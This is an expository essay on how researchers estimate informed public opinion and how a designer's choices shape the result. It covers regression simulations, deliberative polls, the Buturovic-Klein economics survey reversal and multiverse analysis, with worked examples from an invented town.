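# Limiting designer influence on estimates of informed public opinion: rival definitions, sensitivity reporting and adversarial design

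## How informed opinion is estimated, and where the designer decides

Informed public opinion is what a population would think about a political question if its members knew more about politics than they do. Nobody can observe it, so political scientists estimate it from surveys, and some philosophers want governments to act on the estimates. Any estimate needs a definition of "informed", and whoever chooses the definition can change the result, sometimes enough to turn a minority view into a majority view.

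The case for estimating informed opinion starts from how little most people know. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,034 US adults in August 2026, about 65% could name the executive, legislative and judicial branches, the same share as in 2024 (Rozansky 2026, *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*). Some democratic theorists reply that a large public can still outperform a smaller number of more competent people. The political scientist Scott Althaus doubts that this holds for polls. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), he found that the uneven spread of knowledge across social groups often causes surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society.

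Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues that people have little incentive to study economics in order to vote better, because one vote almost never changes an election. His remedy is epistocracy, a family of systems that distribute political power partly according to knowledge. *Finding the Epistocrats*, a paper on how such systems might work, describes an exam to screen out badly informed voters and John Stuart Mill's plan to give more competent voters extra votes. Under the version that Brennan calls "government by simulated oracle", everybody keeps a vote. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he proposed that citizens state their policy preferences, take a test of basic political knowledge and disclose their demographic details. Statisticians would then calculate what a demographically identical but better informed public would support, and the government would act on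 that. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2022), Brennan still expected a system of this sort to outperform democracy, though he thought it would work best where democracy already works well.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, a philosopher at Birkbeck College in London, proposes much the same calculation under the name "modelled democracy" in *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (2022). A long face-to-face interview, of the kind academic election surveys already use, would replace the ballot, and the modelled preferences would decide the election. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects the label epistocracy because nobody loses the vote. Whether a government chosen this way would be legitimate is a separate dispute. Both schemes depend on the same statistical method.

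### The regression method

Althaus developed the version that Ahlstrom-Vij borrows, and others have used close relatives of it on elections. It has six steps.

1. Ask a representative sample for their opinions on policy, and record their demographic details.
2. Give the same people a short test of political knowledge.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their test score and their demographic details.
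4. Leave each person's details alone, raise their score to the maximum, and take the new predicted probability that they favour the policy.
5. Average those probabilities over everyone in the sample. The average is the informed-opinion estimate.
6. Subtract the share who favoured the policy in the survey. The difference, in percentage points, is the information effect.

For a question with two answers the usual model is a logistic regression, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1:

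```
p(K, X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βK + γX))

information effect = 100 × [ (1/N) Σ p(Kmax, Xi) − (1/N) Σ yi ]
```

Here p is the probability that a person with test score K and characteristics X favours the policy, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The number α sets the baseline, β measures how strongly opinion varies with knowledge, and γ measures how strongly it varies with characteristics. If there are several characteristics, each is multiplied by its own γ and the products are added. The analyst estimates α, β and γ from the survey. N is the number of people, i is any one of them, and Σ is the sum over all N. Kmax is the top score, and yi is 1 if person i reported favouring the policy and 0 if not.

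An invented town of 1,000 people illustrates the arithmetic. The question is whether to introduce a local tax to pay for buses. The only characteristic recorded is whether a person rents or owns a home, and the score K is 1 for full marks on the test and 0 otherwise.

| | Full marks | Less than full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 100 people, 70 in favour | 500 people, 250 in favour |
| Homeowners | 200 people, 80 in favour | 200 people, 60 in favour |

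Reported support is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. Fitting the model, with X as 1 for homeowners and 0 for tenants, gives α = 0.03, β = 0.63 and γ = −0.98. Setting K to 1 for everyone gives a tenant a 66% chance of favouring the tax and a homeowner a 42% chance. Tenants make up 60% of the town, so the informed-opinion estimate is 0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 42, or about 56%. The information effect is +10 points, which moves support for the tax from a minority to a majority. A verdict flip is a reversal of this kind caused by a change in the designer's choices.

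The regression keeps everyone in and changes only their score. Counting only the 300 people with full marks would be simpler, and pollsters have done something similar with filter questions that remove the unsure. However, 200 of those 300 are homeowners, in a town where homeowners are a minority, and support among the 300 is 50%. Althaus objects to filtering, and Ahlstrom-Vij repeats the objection, because the people who drop out come mostly from particular social groups, whose needs and values then go missing.

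That gain requires a strong assumption. No tenant was surveyed both before and after learning more, so the analyst compares different people and treats the gap between them as the change that knowledge would cause in one person. If the 100 well-informed tenants differ from the rest in some way that the survey did not record, such as using the bus more, the analyst will mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of knowledge.

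### What Althaus found

Althaus's 1998 article simulated "fully informed" opinion on policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. The public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) has the fullest results, and Ahlstrom-Vij gives the main figures. Across all the survey questions, the average gap between reported and simulated opinion was 6.5 points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals. The collective figure is smaller because people move in both directions. If three quarters of a population shift 12 points towards a policy and the rest shift 12 points away, the total moves by only 6.

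A shift of 6.5 points is enough to overturn a majority of 56 to 44, and Althaus found that the apparent majority or plurality changed "quite frequently". On questions of governance, correcting for information changed the collective preference nearly half the time. On foreign affairs, the simulated public was more dovish than the real one but more willing to see the country involved abroad. It was less conservative on the environment, equal rights and social questions, and more conservative on morality and the reach of government. Individual effects were largest on fiscal questions (15.7 points) and abortion (14.6), and somewhat smaller on gay rights (12.3) and equality (12.1).

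The effects were also larger among high-school dropouts, the poor and people in rural areas than among graduates, the affluent and people in cities or suburbs. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as a sign that the test measures political knowledge, since there are independent reasons to think the first group is less informed. This is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation raises everyone to the same top score. People who start lower have their scores raised by more, so any test on which poorer people did badly would tend to produce the same pattern.

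### The deliberative poll

The other main way to estimate informed opinion is to inform real people instead of simulating the effect of information. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The second set of answers serves as the estimate of informed opinion. This avoids the regression's weakest assumption, because the organisers observe the same people before and after. Althaus objects that a couple of days is too short to acquire the habits of thought and background knowledge that shape how an informed person takes in anything new. The deliberative poll also has a designer, who chooses the briefing and the discussion topics, much as the designer of a knowledge test chooses its questions.

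### Where the designer decides

The designer is the person or body that makes the choices behind an estimate. A specification is one complete set of choices, which produces one estimate. The evidence settles some choices, and designer discretion is the freedom to make those that it does not settle and that change the estimate. The regression method involves designer discretion in six places.

The designer must decide what knowledge counts, and so choose an idealization, meaning a stated set of imagined improvements to people. Jane Mansbridge, whom Althaus quotes in the 2003 book, sets a very demanding ideal that includes the knowledge people would have after living out the consequences of each choice. In the regression, "fully informed" means only that a person gets every test question right. Ahlstrom-Vij considers the objection that such tests leave out situated knowledge, such as what it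 is like to go hungry, and answers that the model preserves this knowledge by holding income and race constant. But this preserves only what poor people already know and doesn't give that knowledge to the rich, and an idealization in which everyone understood hunger might well produce a different majority.

The designer also chooses the test items, which usually ask who holds certain offices, what powers each branch of government has, which party controls Congress, or whether the budget deficit has grown. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents named all three branches, but only 9% named all five rights that the First Amendment protects. A designer who used just one of those items would treat either most of the sample or almost none of it as already informed. Ahlstrom-Vij is not much troubled by the choice, and cites work by Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter showing that people who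 know one area of politics tend to know others, so different scales behave alike. This is decent evidence that two tests will rank people in a similar order. But the simulation moves everybody to the top of the scale, and the evidence does not show where the top should be.

Brennan sees the danger of parties rigging the exam and suggests two remedies, but under either one someone still has to decide what the exam tests. Adopting the existing citizenship exam leaves that decision to the officials who wrote it for another purpose. If voters choose the exam instead, the decision falls to the public whose ignorance prompted the scheme, although Brennan thinks voters may be able to say what makes a good voter even if they cannot answer hard questions about trade.

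The choice of which personal characteristics to hold constant is less obviously political, but it can matter as much. In the invented town, dropping home ownership from the model lowers informed support from 56% to 50%, which is a tie. Althaus holds fifteen characteristics constant, including education, income, race, religion, region, occupation, union membership and party. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that a model that holds nothing constant gives everyone the same average effect and reveals nothing about any particular person, while one that holds every attitude constant rules out any effect of information in advance. The designer has to choose something between these extremes. Ahlstrom-Vij's preferred model holds party identity constant but not authoritarian leanings, because he thinks what people learn early in life affects whether such leanings develop. One could argue the same about party.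 He answers that party predicts opinion less strongly, which makes the distinction a matter of degree.

The form of the model is a technical choice with political consequences. The formula above has a single β, so it assumes that knowledge shifts the opinions of tenants and homeowners in the same direction. If the designer lets the effect of knowledge differ between the two groups, estimated informed support in the town rises again, to 58%. But that figure depends heavily on the 100 tenants with full marks, whose answers are now used to estimate the informed opinion of all 600 tenants. If ten of those 100 switched from support to opposition, the estimate would drop by six points.

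A survey question can ask what people want or what they think is just, and Ahlstrom-Vij allows that modelled democracy could use either. The number of answers also matters. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Larry Bartels simulated fully informed voting in six US presidential elections and found that the winner stayed the same each time, even though incumbents had done almost five points better than they would have with informed voters. In similar studies, the likely outcome changed in one of six Canadian elections with three or four parties and in two of six Swedish elections with eight main parties. With more parties, voters who learn more can shift in more directions. So a designer who reduces an issue to yes or no may hide effects that a longer list of answers would show.

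Last, someone has to summarise the result. Althaus's 6.5 and 12.8 describe the same simulations, and a writer who wants information to seem important will prefer the larger figure. For the town, "support rises by ten points" and "an informed majority backs the tax" are both accurate, but the second sounds far more like an instruction to the council.

Even with only two options at each of the six decision points, there are 64 possible specifications. A report that "56% of an informed public would support the tax" gives the result of one of them, so readers cannot tell whether the other 63 would give similar results, or whether the designer tried several before choosing this one. Ahlstrom-Vij partly addressed this problem by running three models when simulating an informed vote on Britain's membership of the European Union.

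Three further safeguards limit the designer's influence. The first is to use several rival definitions of "informed", each stated in advance, so that the estimate no longer depends on one person's idea of what people ought to know. The second, sensitivity reporting, is to publish the results of every specification the designer ran and show which choices reverse the verdict. The third, adversarial design, is to have people from opposed camps write the test, the questions and the briefing together, and agree before they see any data on what each possible result would mean.

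## Writing down rival definitions of "informed"

A definition of "informed" is usable if a stranger could apply it to a list of respondents and pick out the same people as its author. "Answers all five of these questions correctly, with 'don't know' scored as wrong" meets that standard, but "understands the issues" does not. A designer therefore has to write down the questions, the accepted answers, how to treat people who are unsure, and which score counts as the top. Four definitions have serious defenders, and each benefits someone.

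### Four definitions and whom they favour

The usual definition of "informed" is a high score on a civics test. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, likens it to a "Political IQ" test, with questions such as how many senators each state has. The questions are easy to ask and score, and academic election surveys already include them. People with a lot of schooling and an interest in politics do well on these tests, so the definition favours them. It also favours the policies they prefer, because the regression method moves everyone else's predicted opinion towards that of high scorers in similar circumstances.

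A designer could instead ask for the facts that bear on the policy in question. Someone deciding about foreign aid has more use for the size of the aid budget than for the name of the chief justice. But whoever picks the facts has a great deal of power. In the invented town with the bus tax, the number of residents without a car would help the case for the tax, and the tax's yearly cost to a household would hurt it. Both facts are true and relevant, and a test could easily include only one.

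Another definition counts people as informed if they agree with economists, who study some of the policy effects that voters cannot see for themselves. The Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University once put the same questions about the economy to 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists, and the two groups answered very differently. If the economists are right, most of the public has a lot to learn. However, people must accept certain conclusions to meet this definition, not just know certain facts as they would for a civics test. It favours the side whose policies economists tend to like, which is usually the right on questions such as rent control and free trade.

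Last, "informed" can mean having gone through a deliberative poll. The participants are ordinary people who can ask their own questions and don't have to pass a test. The definition favours whoever wrote the briefing, and probably policies whose merits a speaker can explain in a weekend.

### General knowledge against relevant facts

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens tested whether a score for general political knowledge can stand in for knowledge of the relevant facts, such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling and what share of the US federal budget goes to foreign aid. He analysed ordinary survey data and also ran randomised experiments inside surveys, in which some respondents learned a fact before giving their opinion and others did not. Because chance decided who learned the fact, he did not have to assume,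 as the regression requires, that well-informed and badly informed people are otherwise alike.

The facts changed opinions, and standard measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the change. The effect was largest among people who knew most about politics in general. This is a problem for the civics definition, because if high scorers change their minds on hearing a fact, they had not taken it into account before. A simulation that raises everyone to their level of general knowledge would still leave the public without that fact.

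Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the regression with a deliberative poll and got a more reassuring result. He applied both methods to the same respondents, so any difference between the estimates could not be due to different samples. With both methods, he found that political awareness strongly affects what individuals say they want, but that individual changes tend to cancel out. Collective opinion therefore usually moved only modestly, though it moved substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis concluded that the broad similarity of the two sets of estimates lends some support to both methods.

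That is real evidence, but some of the agreement is to be expected, because two estimates that both stay close to reported opinion will be close to each other whatever their merits. The informative cases are the minority of issues on which opinion shifts a lot, and a designer who has to report on one policy needs to know whether the methods agree on that policy.

Gilens and Sturgis can both be right if the civics score works well on issues where high scorers also know the relevant facts, and badly on issues where almost nobody knows them. Foreign aid is plausibly one of the latter. A designer can check by asking a few policy-specific questions and counting how many of the top civics scorers answer them correctly.

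### An economics test that reversed its result

The clearest case in which changing the questions undid a conclusion comes from Zeljka Buturovic, a researcher at the polling firm Zogby International, and Daniel Klein, an economist at George Mason University. Their 2010 paper, *Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology, and Other Variables*, reported a December 2008 survey of 4,835 American adults. They measured what they called economic enlightenment, which comes close to agreement with economists, and compared political groups. They did not simulate informed opinion, but anyone who put their scores into a regression to do so would carry over any slant in the questions.

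Respondents read eight statements and chose from "strongly agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree", "strongly disagree" and "not sure". An answer counted as wrong if the respondent disagreed that restrictions on development make housing less affordable, that compulsory licensing raises the price of professional services, that the standard of living has risen in thirty years, that rent control leads to shortages, or that minimum wages raise unemployment. It also counted as wrong if the respondent agreed that the company with the largest market share is a monopoly, that American companies exploit their third-world workers, or that free trade leads to unemployment.

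In the Wall Street Journal column *Are You Smarter Than a Fifth Grader?*, Klein (2010) reported the average number of wrong answers out of eight.

| Group | Average wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Progressive or very liberal | 5.26 |
| Liberal | 4.69 |
| Moderate | 3.67 |
| Conservative | 1.67 |
| Libertarian | 1.38 |
| Very conservative | 1.30 |

On the housing statement, 67.6% of progressives answered wrongly, compared with 15.7% of libertarians. Klein called the overall answer "unequivocal" and wrote that the left "flunks Econ 101".

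Klein counted an answer as wrong only if it was on the wrong side, and never counted "not sure" as wrong, to give leeway to people who found a statement ambiguous. A respondent who ticked "not sure" eight times would therefore have had no errors and would have beaten the average of every group. A respondent who ticked boxes at random would have averaged 3.2 errors, because two of the five boxes were wrong each time. Moderates, liberals and progressives all averaged more errors than that. Ignorance alone cannot explain such scores, so something must have drawn these groups towards the answers that the authors marked as wrong.

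Klein attributed the left's worse results to bad economics. He admitted in the column that no statement specifically challenged conservatives or libertarians, and the journal article listed the same imbalance among its caveats. But he argued that four of the statements, on licensing, living standards, monopoly and trade, did not specifically challenge the left either, and the left did worse on those too. On monopoly, 31% of progressives were wrong, compared with 13% of conservatives and 7% of libertarians. His argument was reasonable, and critics had to find another explanation for the pattern.

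Econ Journal Watch, which Klein edits and which had published the article, invited eleven online critics to write up their objections, and four did. David Ruccio, an economist at the University of Notre Dame, titled his comment *A Rigged Test*. Others had already attacked the selection of statements. RealClearMarkets' *Are You Smarter Than Daniel Klein?* (2010), a critique by the statistician Nate Silver, pointed out that the survey had included 16 such questions, of which the authors had used eight. They left out, without explanation, a question about whether poverty causes crime.

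Hill (2010), in *The Unenlightening "Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology and Other Variables"*, explained how respondents could get these scores without knowing any economics. He imagined respondents with firm political views who assume that policies they like have good effects and policies they dislike have bad ones. A libertarian of this sort dislikes rent control, thinks shortages are bad, and so agrees that rent control causes shortages. A progressive of this sort likes rent control and disagrees. By Hill's count, the ignorant libertarian would score better than the ignorant progressive on seven of the eight statements.

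He also disputed the official answers. Economists choose between models, and in some, employers have enough power over wages that a minimum wage need not reduce employment. Free trade plainly causes unemployment among workers whose industries lose to imports, even if total employment does not fall. Buturovic and Klein had told readers to take each statement as a broad claim about overall consequences. Yet they defended their answer on the minimum wage by imagining one of $20 an hour, which was not in force anywhere.

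Kuehn (2010), in *Identification Problems in Economic Enlightenment Surveys*, made the objection that matters most for a designer. He argued that whether someone gives the "right" answer depends on how much economics they understand, how readily they answer a factual question with their values, and whether the official answer suits those values. The survey combines all three in one score, and Kuehn added that neither clearer wording nor more questions that challenge the political right would separate them.

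### The second test

Buturovic and Klein nevertheless wrote nine more statements, and in December 2010 they put all 17 to a new group of respondents. Econ Journal Watch's *New Buturovic-Klein Survey on Economic Enlightenment, Results Coming May 2011* listed the questions in advance. The original eight were unchanged. The new statements all challenged conservative or libertarian positions, and they covered the value of a dollar to rich and poor, immigration, war, abortion, drugs (two statements), guns and voluntary transactions (two statements).

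*Economic Enlightenment Revisited* (Buturovic and Klein, 2011) reported that all groups now did poorly, each tending to do relatively badly on the statements that challenged its views, and that the new results "vitiated" the earlier evidence that the left was worse. Among libertarians, 89% agreed that drug prohibition fails to reduce access to drugs, which counted as wrong because prohibition makes drugs harder and more expensive to get. Almost 44% of the very conservative and almost 31% of libertarians denied that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, compared with 4% of progressives.

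In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Everyone Rejects Inconvenient Facts*, Klein said he ran the test again because the pushback had made him wonder whether the critics were right, but also because "I was hoping to vindicate what we'd done". He expected libertarians, his own side, to cope well with inconvenient statements. In *I Was Wrong, and So Are You*, an article in The Atlantic, Klein (2011) retracted the column and blamed myside bias, the tendency to judge a statement by how well it fits one's settled position, in himself as well as in the respondents. He wrote that he and Buturovic had known the first eight statements were slanted, but these were the statements they had (reproduced in Mockingbird's *Anne's A, Burt's B, and the Conclusive Convenience of the "Myside"*).

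Because of Kuehn's objection, we can't conclude that the 17-question test is the fair one and that left and right know equally little. Suppose, for illustration, that left and right understand economics equally well, and that everyone gets a statement wrong 60% of the time if it challenges their side and 10% of the time otherwise.

| Statements in the test | Average errors, left | Average errors, right |
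|---|---|---|
| 8 that challenge the left | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 that challenge the right | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| All 17 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

The designer can produce any ranking by choosing the mix of statements. If one side really did know more, a designer could still add statements that side dislikes until the scores were level, so equal scores don't prove that the test is fair.

John Markley, a blogger sympathetic to libertarianism, thought the rebalancing had made the test worse. Markley (2011), in *Thoughts on Daniel Klein's studies of economic literacy*, argued that most people would take "access" to drugs or guns to mean being able to get them at all, which makes the libertarian answer defensible. He also objected to the statement that both parties to a voluntary transaction necessarily end up better off. The statement is false because people make mistakes, but someone who thinks trades almost always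 benefit both sides and someone who thinks they never do would both correctly answer "disagree". Markley compared it to asking whether the Earth is 5 billion years old. People who know it is roughly 4.5 billion might agree and lose the point, while people who think it is a few thousand years old would disagree and gain it.

This is a good criticism of the nine new statements, though it doesn't make the first eight any better. Hill criticised statements that counted against the left, and Markley mostly criticised statements that counted against the right. But both rejected the statement about exploited workers, because the answer depends on a moral judgement about what counts as exploitation. When critics from opposite sides object to the same item, the designer has a strong reason to drop it.

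The advance list also appears to contain a mistake. It gave "disagree" as the unenlightened answer to the statements about access to drugs and guns, the reverse of the scoring Klein later described. Under the printed key, at most 11% of libertarians would have been wrong about drugs, instead of 89%. A designer who publishes an answer key should have someone outside the project check it.

Changing the questions, and with them the definition, reversed the conclusion about politics but not the one about education. On both tests, economic enlightenment was almost unrelated to having gone to college, at least among people willing to take such a survey.

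The correction reached fewer people than the mistake. Econ Journal Watch's counters show 31,538 downloads of the first article and 7,407 of the second. Klein told the journalist Ryan Chittum that the Wall Street Journal had declined a follow-up, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Columnist Recants, but the WSJ Edit Page Won't Hear it* (2011). If the authors had written both sets of statements at the start and published the results together, nobody could have circulated one without the other.

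### Civic facts and contested claims

Ahlstrom-Vij defends knowledge tests by arguing that the mix of items barely matters, which seems to conflict with this episode. His evidence for this claim, from Delli Carpini and Keeter, also supports his reply to the charge that such tests are elitist. Critics object that the items are whatever professors think worth knowing, and ask why a bus driver should need to name the chief justice. He replies that the driver doesn't need to, but that the question is useful because people who can answer it generally know more about the rest of politics too.

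The defence is plausible for civic facts but fails for statements like those of Buturovic and Klein. Anyone who doubts that the US government has three branches can look at the Constitution, and a conservative and a progressive will find the same thing there. Values also have little influence on such answers, because neither side has much to gain from getting the number of senators wrong. No comparable record settles whether minimum wages raise unemployment. The answer depends on how high the minimum is, how employers behave, and a comparison with a world without the law.

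Factual questions aren't necessarily neutral, though. Hill accepted that the statement about living standards was factual, yet 61% of progressives got it wrong, against 13% of conservatives. Some standard civics items have a similar problem, such as whether the budget deficit has grown. The answer is a matter of record, but growth reflects badly on whichever party is in office.

In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin sensibly argues that where well-informed people clearly disagree about a policy's effects, supporting or opposing it should not in itself count as evidence of ignorance. A designer can apply this rule to each test item by noting which source settles the answer and which side a wrong answer would favour. If no source settles it, the item does not belong in a test of civic facts, though it may belong in a separate definition of "informed" that is openly labelled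 as agreement with economists.

Even for tests of civic facts, the evidence from Delli Carpini and Keeter supports less than Ahlstrom-Vij needs. It shows that the same kinds of people do well on different tests, which may reflect schooling or interest in politics as much as the knowledge a decision requires. Two tests can also agree about nearly everyone and still lead to different conclusions about informed opinion.

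In the invented town, the informed-opinion estimate was 58% when the effect of knowledge could differ between tenants and homeowners, and 70 of the 100 tenants with full marks favoured the bus tax. Suppose a slightly different civics test gives full marks to 14 other tenants, all against the tax, in place of 14 who were for it. The two tests classify 972 of the town's 1,000 people identically. But support among tenants with full marks falls to 56%, and the estimate falls to 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 40, or 49.6%, which is a verdict flip. This is an extreme case, since chance would hardly ever produce such a one-sided swap. But adding a question about bus timetables or property tax could have a similar effect, because the people who know the answer would differ in their views from those who don't.

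### Telling rivals from restatements

Two definitions of "informed" are rivals if choosing between them could change the conclusion. Otherwise, one restates the other. Definitions can have different names without being rivals, and they can be rivals even if their scores are highly correlated.

1. Describe a person who meets one definition and fails the other. If no such person could exist, the definitions are the same and one can go.
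2. Apply both definitions to the same respondents, and count how many people meet only one.
3. Produce the informed-opinion estimate under each, keeping the model, the personal characteristics and the opinion question the same, so that the definition is the only thing that changes.
4. Work out how large a gap chance could produce. One way is to draw a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, recalculate both estimates, and do this a thousand times or so.
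5. Compare the gap with a tolerance chosen before seeing the results, such as three points, and with the distance between the estimates and 50%.

Suppose the town also tests everyone on what the bus plan would cost a household and which routes it would pay for.

| | Full marks in civics | Full marks on the bus plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 100 people, 70 in favour | 300 people, 165 in favour |
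| Homeowners | 200 people, 80 in favour | 100 people, 30 in favour |
| Informed-opinion estimate | 58% | 45% |

Suppose 150 people get full marks on both tests. Then half of those with full marks in civics also know the bus plan, compared with 36% of everyone else. The scores are correlated, as Delli Carpini and Keeter would lead one to expect, but 400 people meet only one of the definitions. The definitions are rivals because they give estimates 13 points apart, on opposite sides of 50%. The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is at most about 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

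Two definitions may differ even when the gap between them is within the tolerance, because chance can hide a real difference in a small sample. To treat them as the same, the designer also needs the range of gaps from step 4 to lie within the tolerance. If the sample is too small for that, the designer should keep both definitions and call the comparison undecided.

The result of comparing two definitions holds only for the issue tested. Defining "informed" by civics scores or by knowledge of policy facts might give the same estimate on a moral question where few facts are in dispute, but very different estimates on foreign aid. So the designer has to repeat the comparison for each policy and cannot rely on a general finding that the two kinds of test give similar estimates.

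Keeping restatements in the list makes a result look more robust than it is. Suppose the town adds two more civics tests, and each gives an estimate of about 58%. The council would then see three definitions in favour of the tax and one against, and might take that as a clear answer. But the three-to-one count would only reflect how many civics tests somebody had written. If the council counted the civics tests as three versions of one definition, it would see one definition in favour of the tax and one, based on the bus facts, against.

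## Deciding which specifications belong in the set

A designer has to combine each definition of "informed" with choices about the data and the model, so a few definitions soon produce hundreds of estimates. A specification set is all the specifications the designer runs and reports together. For example, an analyst in the invented town could list every option that anyone might suggest for the bus tax.

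| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "informed" | Civics test, facts about the bus plan, or agreement with economists | 3 |
| "Don't know" answers | Score as wrong, or leave the person out | 2 |
| Characteristics held constant | Home ownership, car ownership and party, each in or out | 8 |
| Form of the model | Logistic regression, or a close relative called probit | 2 |
| Opinion question | "Do you want the tax?" or "Would the tax be fair?" | 2 |
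| Data | Spring survey or autumn survey | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 384 specifications. A deliberative poll would add only a few more, since it has no test to score and no regression to fit. The characteristics add the most, because each optional one doubles the total. If all fifteen of Althaus's characteristics were optional, they alone would give 32,768 combinations.

Multiverse analysis means running all the defensible combinations and reporting the results together. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed it in 2016. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes their definition, which refers to "different reasonable choices for data processing". Steegen and colleagues applied the method to a published study of how women's fertility and relationship status relate to their political attitudes, using between 120 and 210 specifications. They took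 many of the options from earlier papers by the researchers who had done that study.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman later described the multiverse exercise, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, as mainly a tool for criticising a study by showing what else its authors might plausibly have reported. For that purpose, an option is reasonable if those authors might have used it. Estimating informed opinion requires a stricter standard, because the aim is to find out what the public would favour.

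### Equivalent, unequal and unknown options

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) propose a stricter standard in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, sorting each choice by what the analyst knows about its options before seeing the results.

- **Equivalent options (Type E).** Nobody has a good reason to expect one to be better, so any difference in the results comes from chance or quirks of the data. These options belong together in one set.
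- **Unequal options (Type N).** Evidence or theory favours one of them. The analyst should normally drop the worse one, or run it separately if it is interesting in its own right.
- **Unknown (Type U).** The options probably differ, but nobody can say which is better. The analyst should run a separate set for each and treat the results as exploratory.

An option can be worse than another because it measures something badly. Del Giudice and Gangestad's example is a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. One of its questionnaires had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores was signal and the rest noise. A single item would have a reliability of only about 0.14, and four items about 0.39. Orben and Przybylski nonetheless included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures.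 A designer who did the same with a ten-question knowledge test would have 1,023 possible subsets of questions, nearly all of them noisier than the full test. Noise usually makes knowledge look less closely related to opinion than it is, so the set as a whole would understate the information effect.

An option can also answer a different question from the one asked. Suppose the town's survey records who belongs to the group campaigning for the bus tax. People join because they know a lot about the plan or because they strongly favour the tax. Members who know little will mostly have joined because they favour the tax, so among members, those who know more will tend to favour it less. An analyst who holds membership constant will mistake this pattern for an effect of knowledge and underestimate informed support.

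Finally, an option may leave too little data for a precise estimate. In one analysis that Del Giudice and Gangestad cite, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people depending on whom the researchers excluded.

A few worse options can make most of the set flawed, because each is combined with every option for the other choices. If an analyst makes five yes-or-no choices and one option is clearly better each time, only one of the 32 combinations uses the better option every time, about 3% of the set. With three options for each choice, the share falls to 0.4%. In the town's list, 128 specifications use the civics test, and half of them leave out home ownership. In the simplest model, leaving it out turned a majority for the tax into a tie. If the other choices barely matter, a reader will see 64 specifications with a majority for the tax and 64 with a tie, and may think the evidence is evenly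 split when all 64 ties come from the same mistake.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 300 fictional patients in whom inflammation had an effect of 0.20 on depression. They then mechanically tried every combination of 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of variables to hold constant and four ways of treating extreme values, which gave 1,216 specifications. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, and their median was 0.01, so anyone who relied on the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

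Much of the trouble came from the half of the specifications that held fatigue constant. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so holding it constant distorts the result, just as holding campaign membership constant would in the town. Real researchers might not know this, and might believe that inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore treated fatigue as an unknown and ran one set of specifications with it and one without. Removing the worse options for the other choices left six specifications in each set, from two measures and three cut-offs for extreme values, and eliminated about 99% of the original set.

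The same sorting shrinks the town's list from 384 to 24.

1. Leaving out people who answer "don't know" is the worse option, given Althaus's objection to filtering. Dropping it leaves 192.
2. Home ownership and car ownership both plausibly affect what people know about buses and what they think of the tax, so the model should include them. That leaves 48.
3. Whether the tax would be fair is a different question from whether people want it, and belongs in a separate analysis. That leaves 24.
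4. Logistic and probit models give nearly the same answers, and so should the two surveys if nothing relevant happened between them. These options are equivalent and stay together.
5. Party is unknown, since it may be a cause or a result of what people know. The analyst should report the specifications with party separately from those without.

The analyst ends up with four specifications for each combination of a definition and a treatment of party.

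The three definitions of "informed" do not fit the scheme. Del Giudice and Gangestad assume a fixed quantity, such as the effect of inflammation on depression, and compare options by how well each estimates it. Choosing between a civics test and facts about the bus plan changes the quantity itself. More data could show that the two give different answers, as they do in the town, but not which kind of knowledge ought to count. Results should therefore be reported separately for each definition, as they are for unknowns, but here research may never settle the choice.

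### The dispute over 3.6 billion estimates

Researchers have disagreed sharply about how strict the sorting should be. In June 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, examined four much-studied topics: the generosity of welfare states, democratisation, public goods in the regions of China, and trust in institutions. For each they varied five things:

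- the covariates, meaning the other variables held constant;
- the sample of places and years;
- the definition of the outcome;
- the fixed effects, which are adjustments for stable differences between places and for changes that affect every place in the same year;
- the method of calculating standard errors, which measure how much an estimate could vary by chance.

The welfare analysis covered 33 countries from 1960 to 2016. Its 18 explanatory variables gave 262,143 combinations. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran each combination in 1,512 variants, using 7 groups of countries, 3 periods, 6 measures of welfare generosity, 4 fixed-effect structures and 3 kinds of standard error. That made 396,360,216 regressions. Each regression estimates an effect for several variables, so the four topics together yielded more than 3.6 billion estimates.

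Ganslmeier and Vlandas found that most of the welfare variables had a statistically significant effect in only 20% to 40% of the estimates. They called an effect significant if chance would produce so large an estimate less than 10% of the time when there was no real relationship. Nearly all the variables also had many significant estimates in both directions. Their article for the Social Policy Association, *Taking stock of welfare state determinants*, gives the example of union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, which went with higher social spending, lower spending or neither, depending on the specification.

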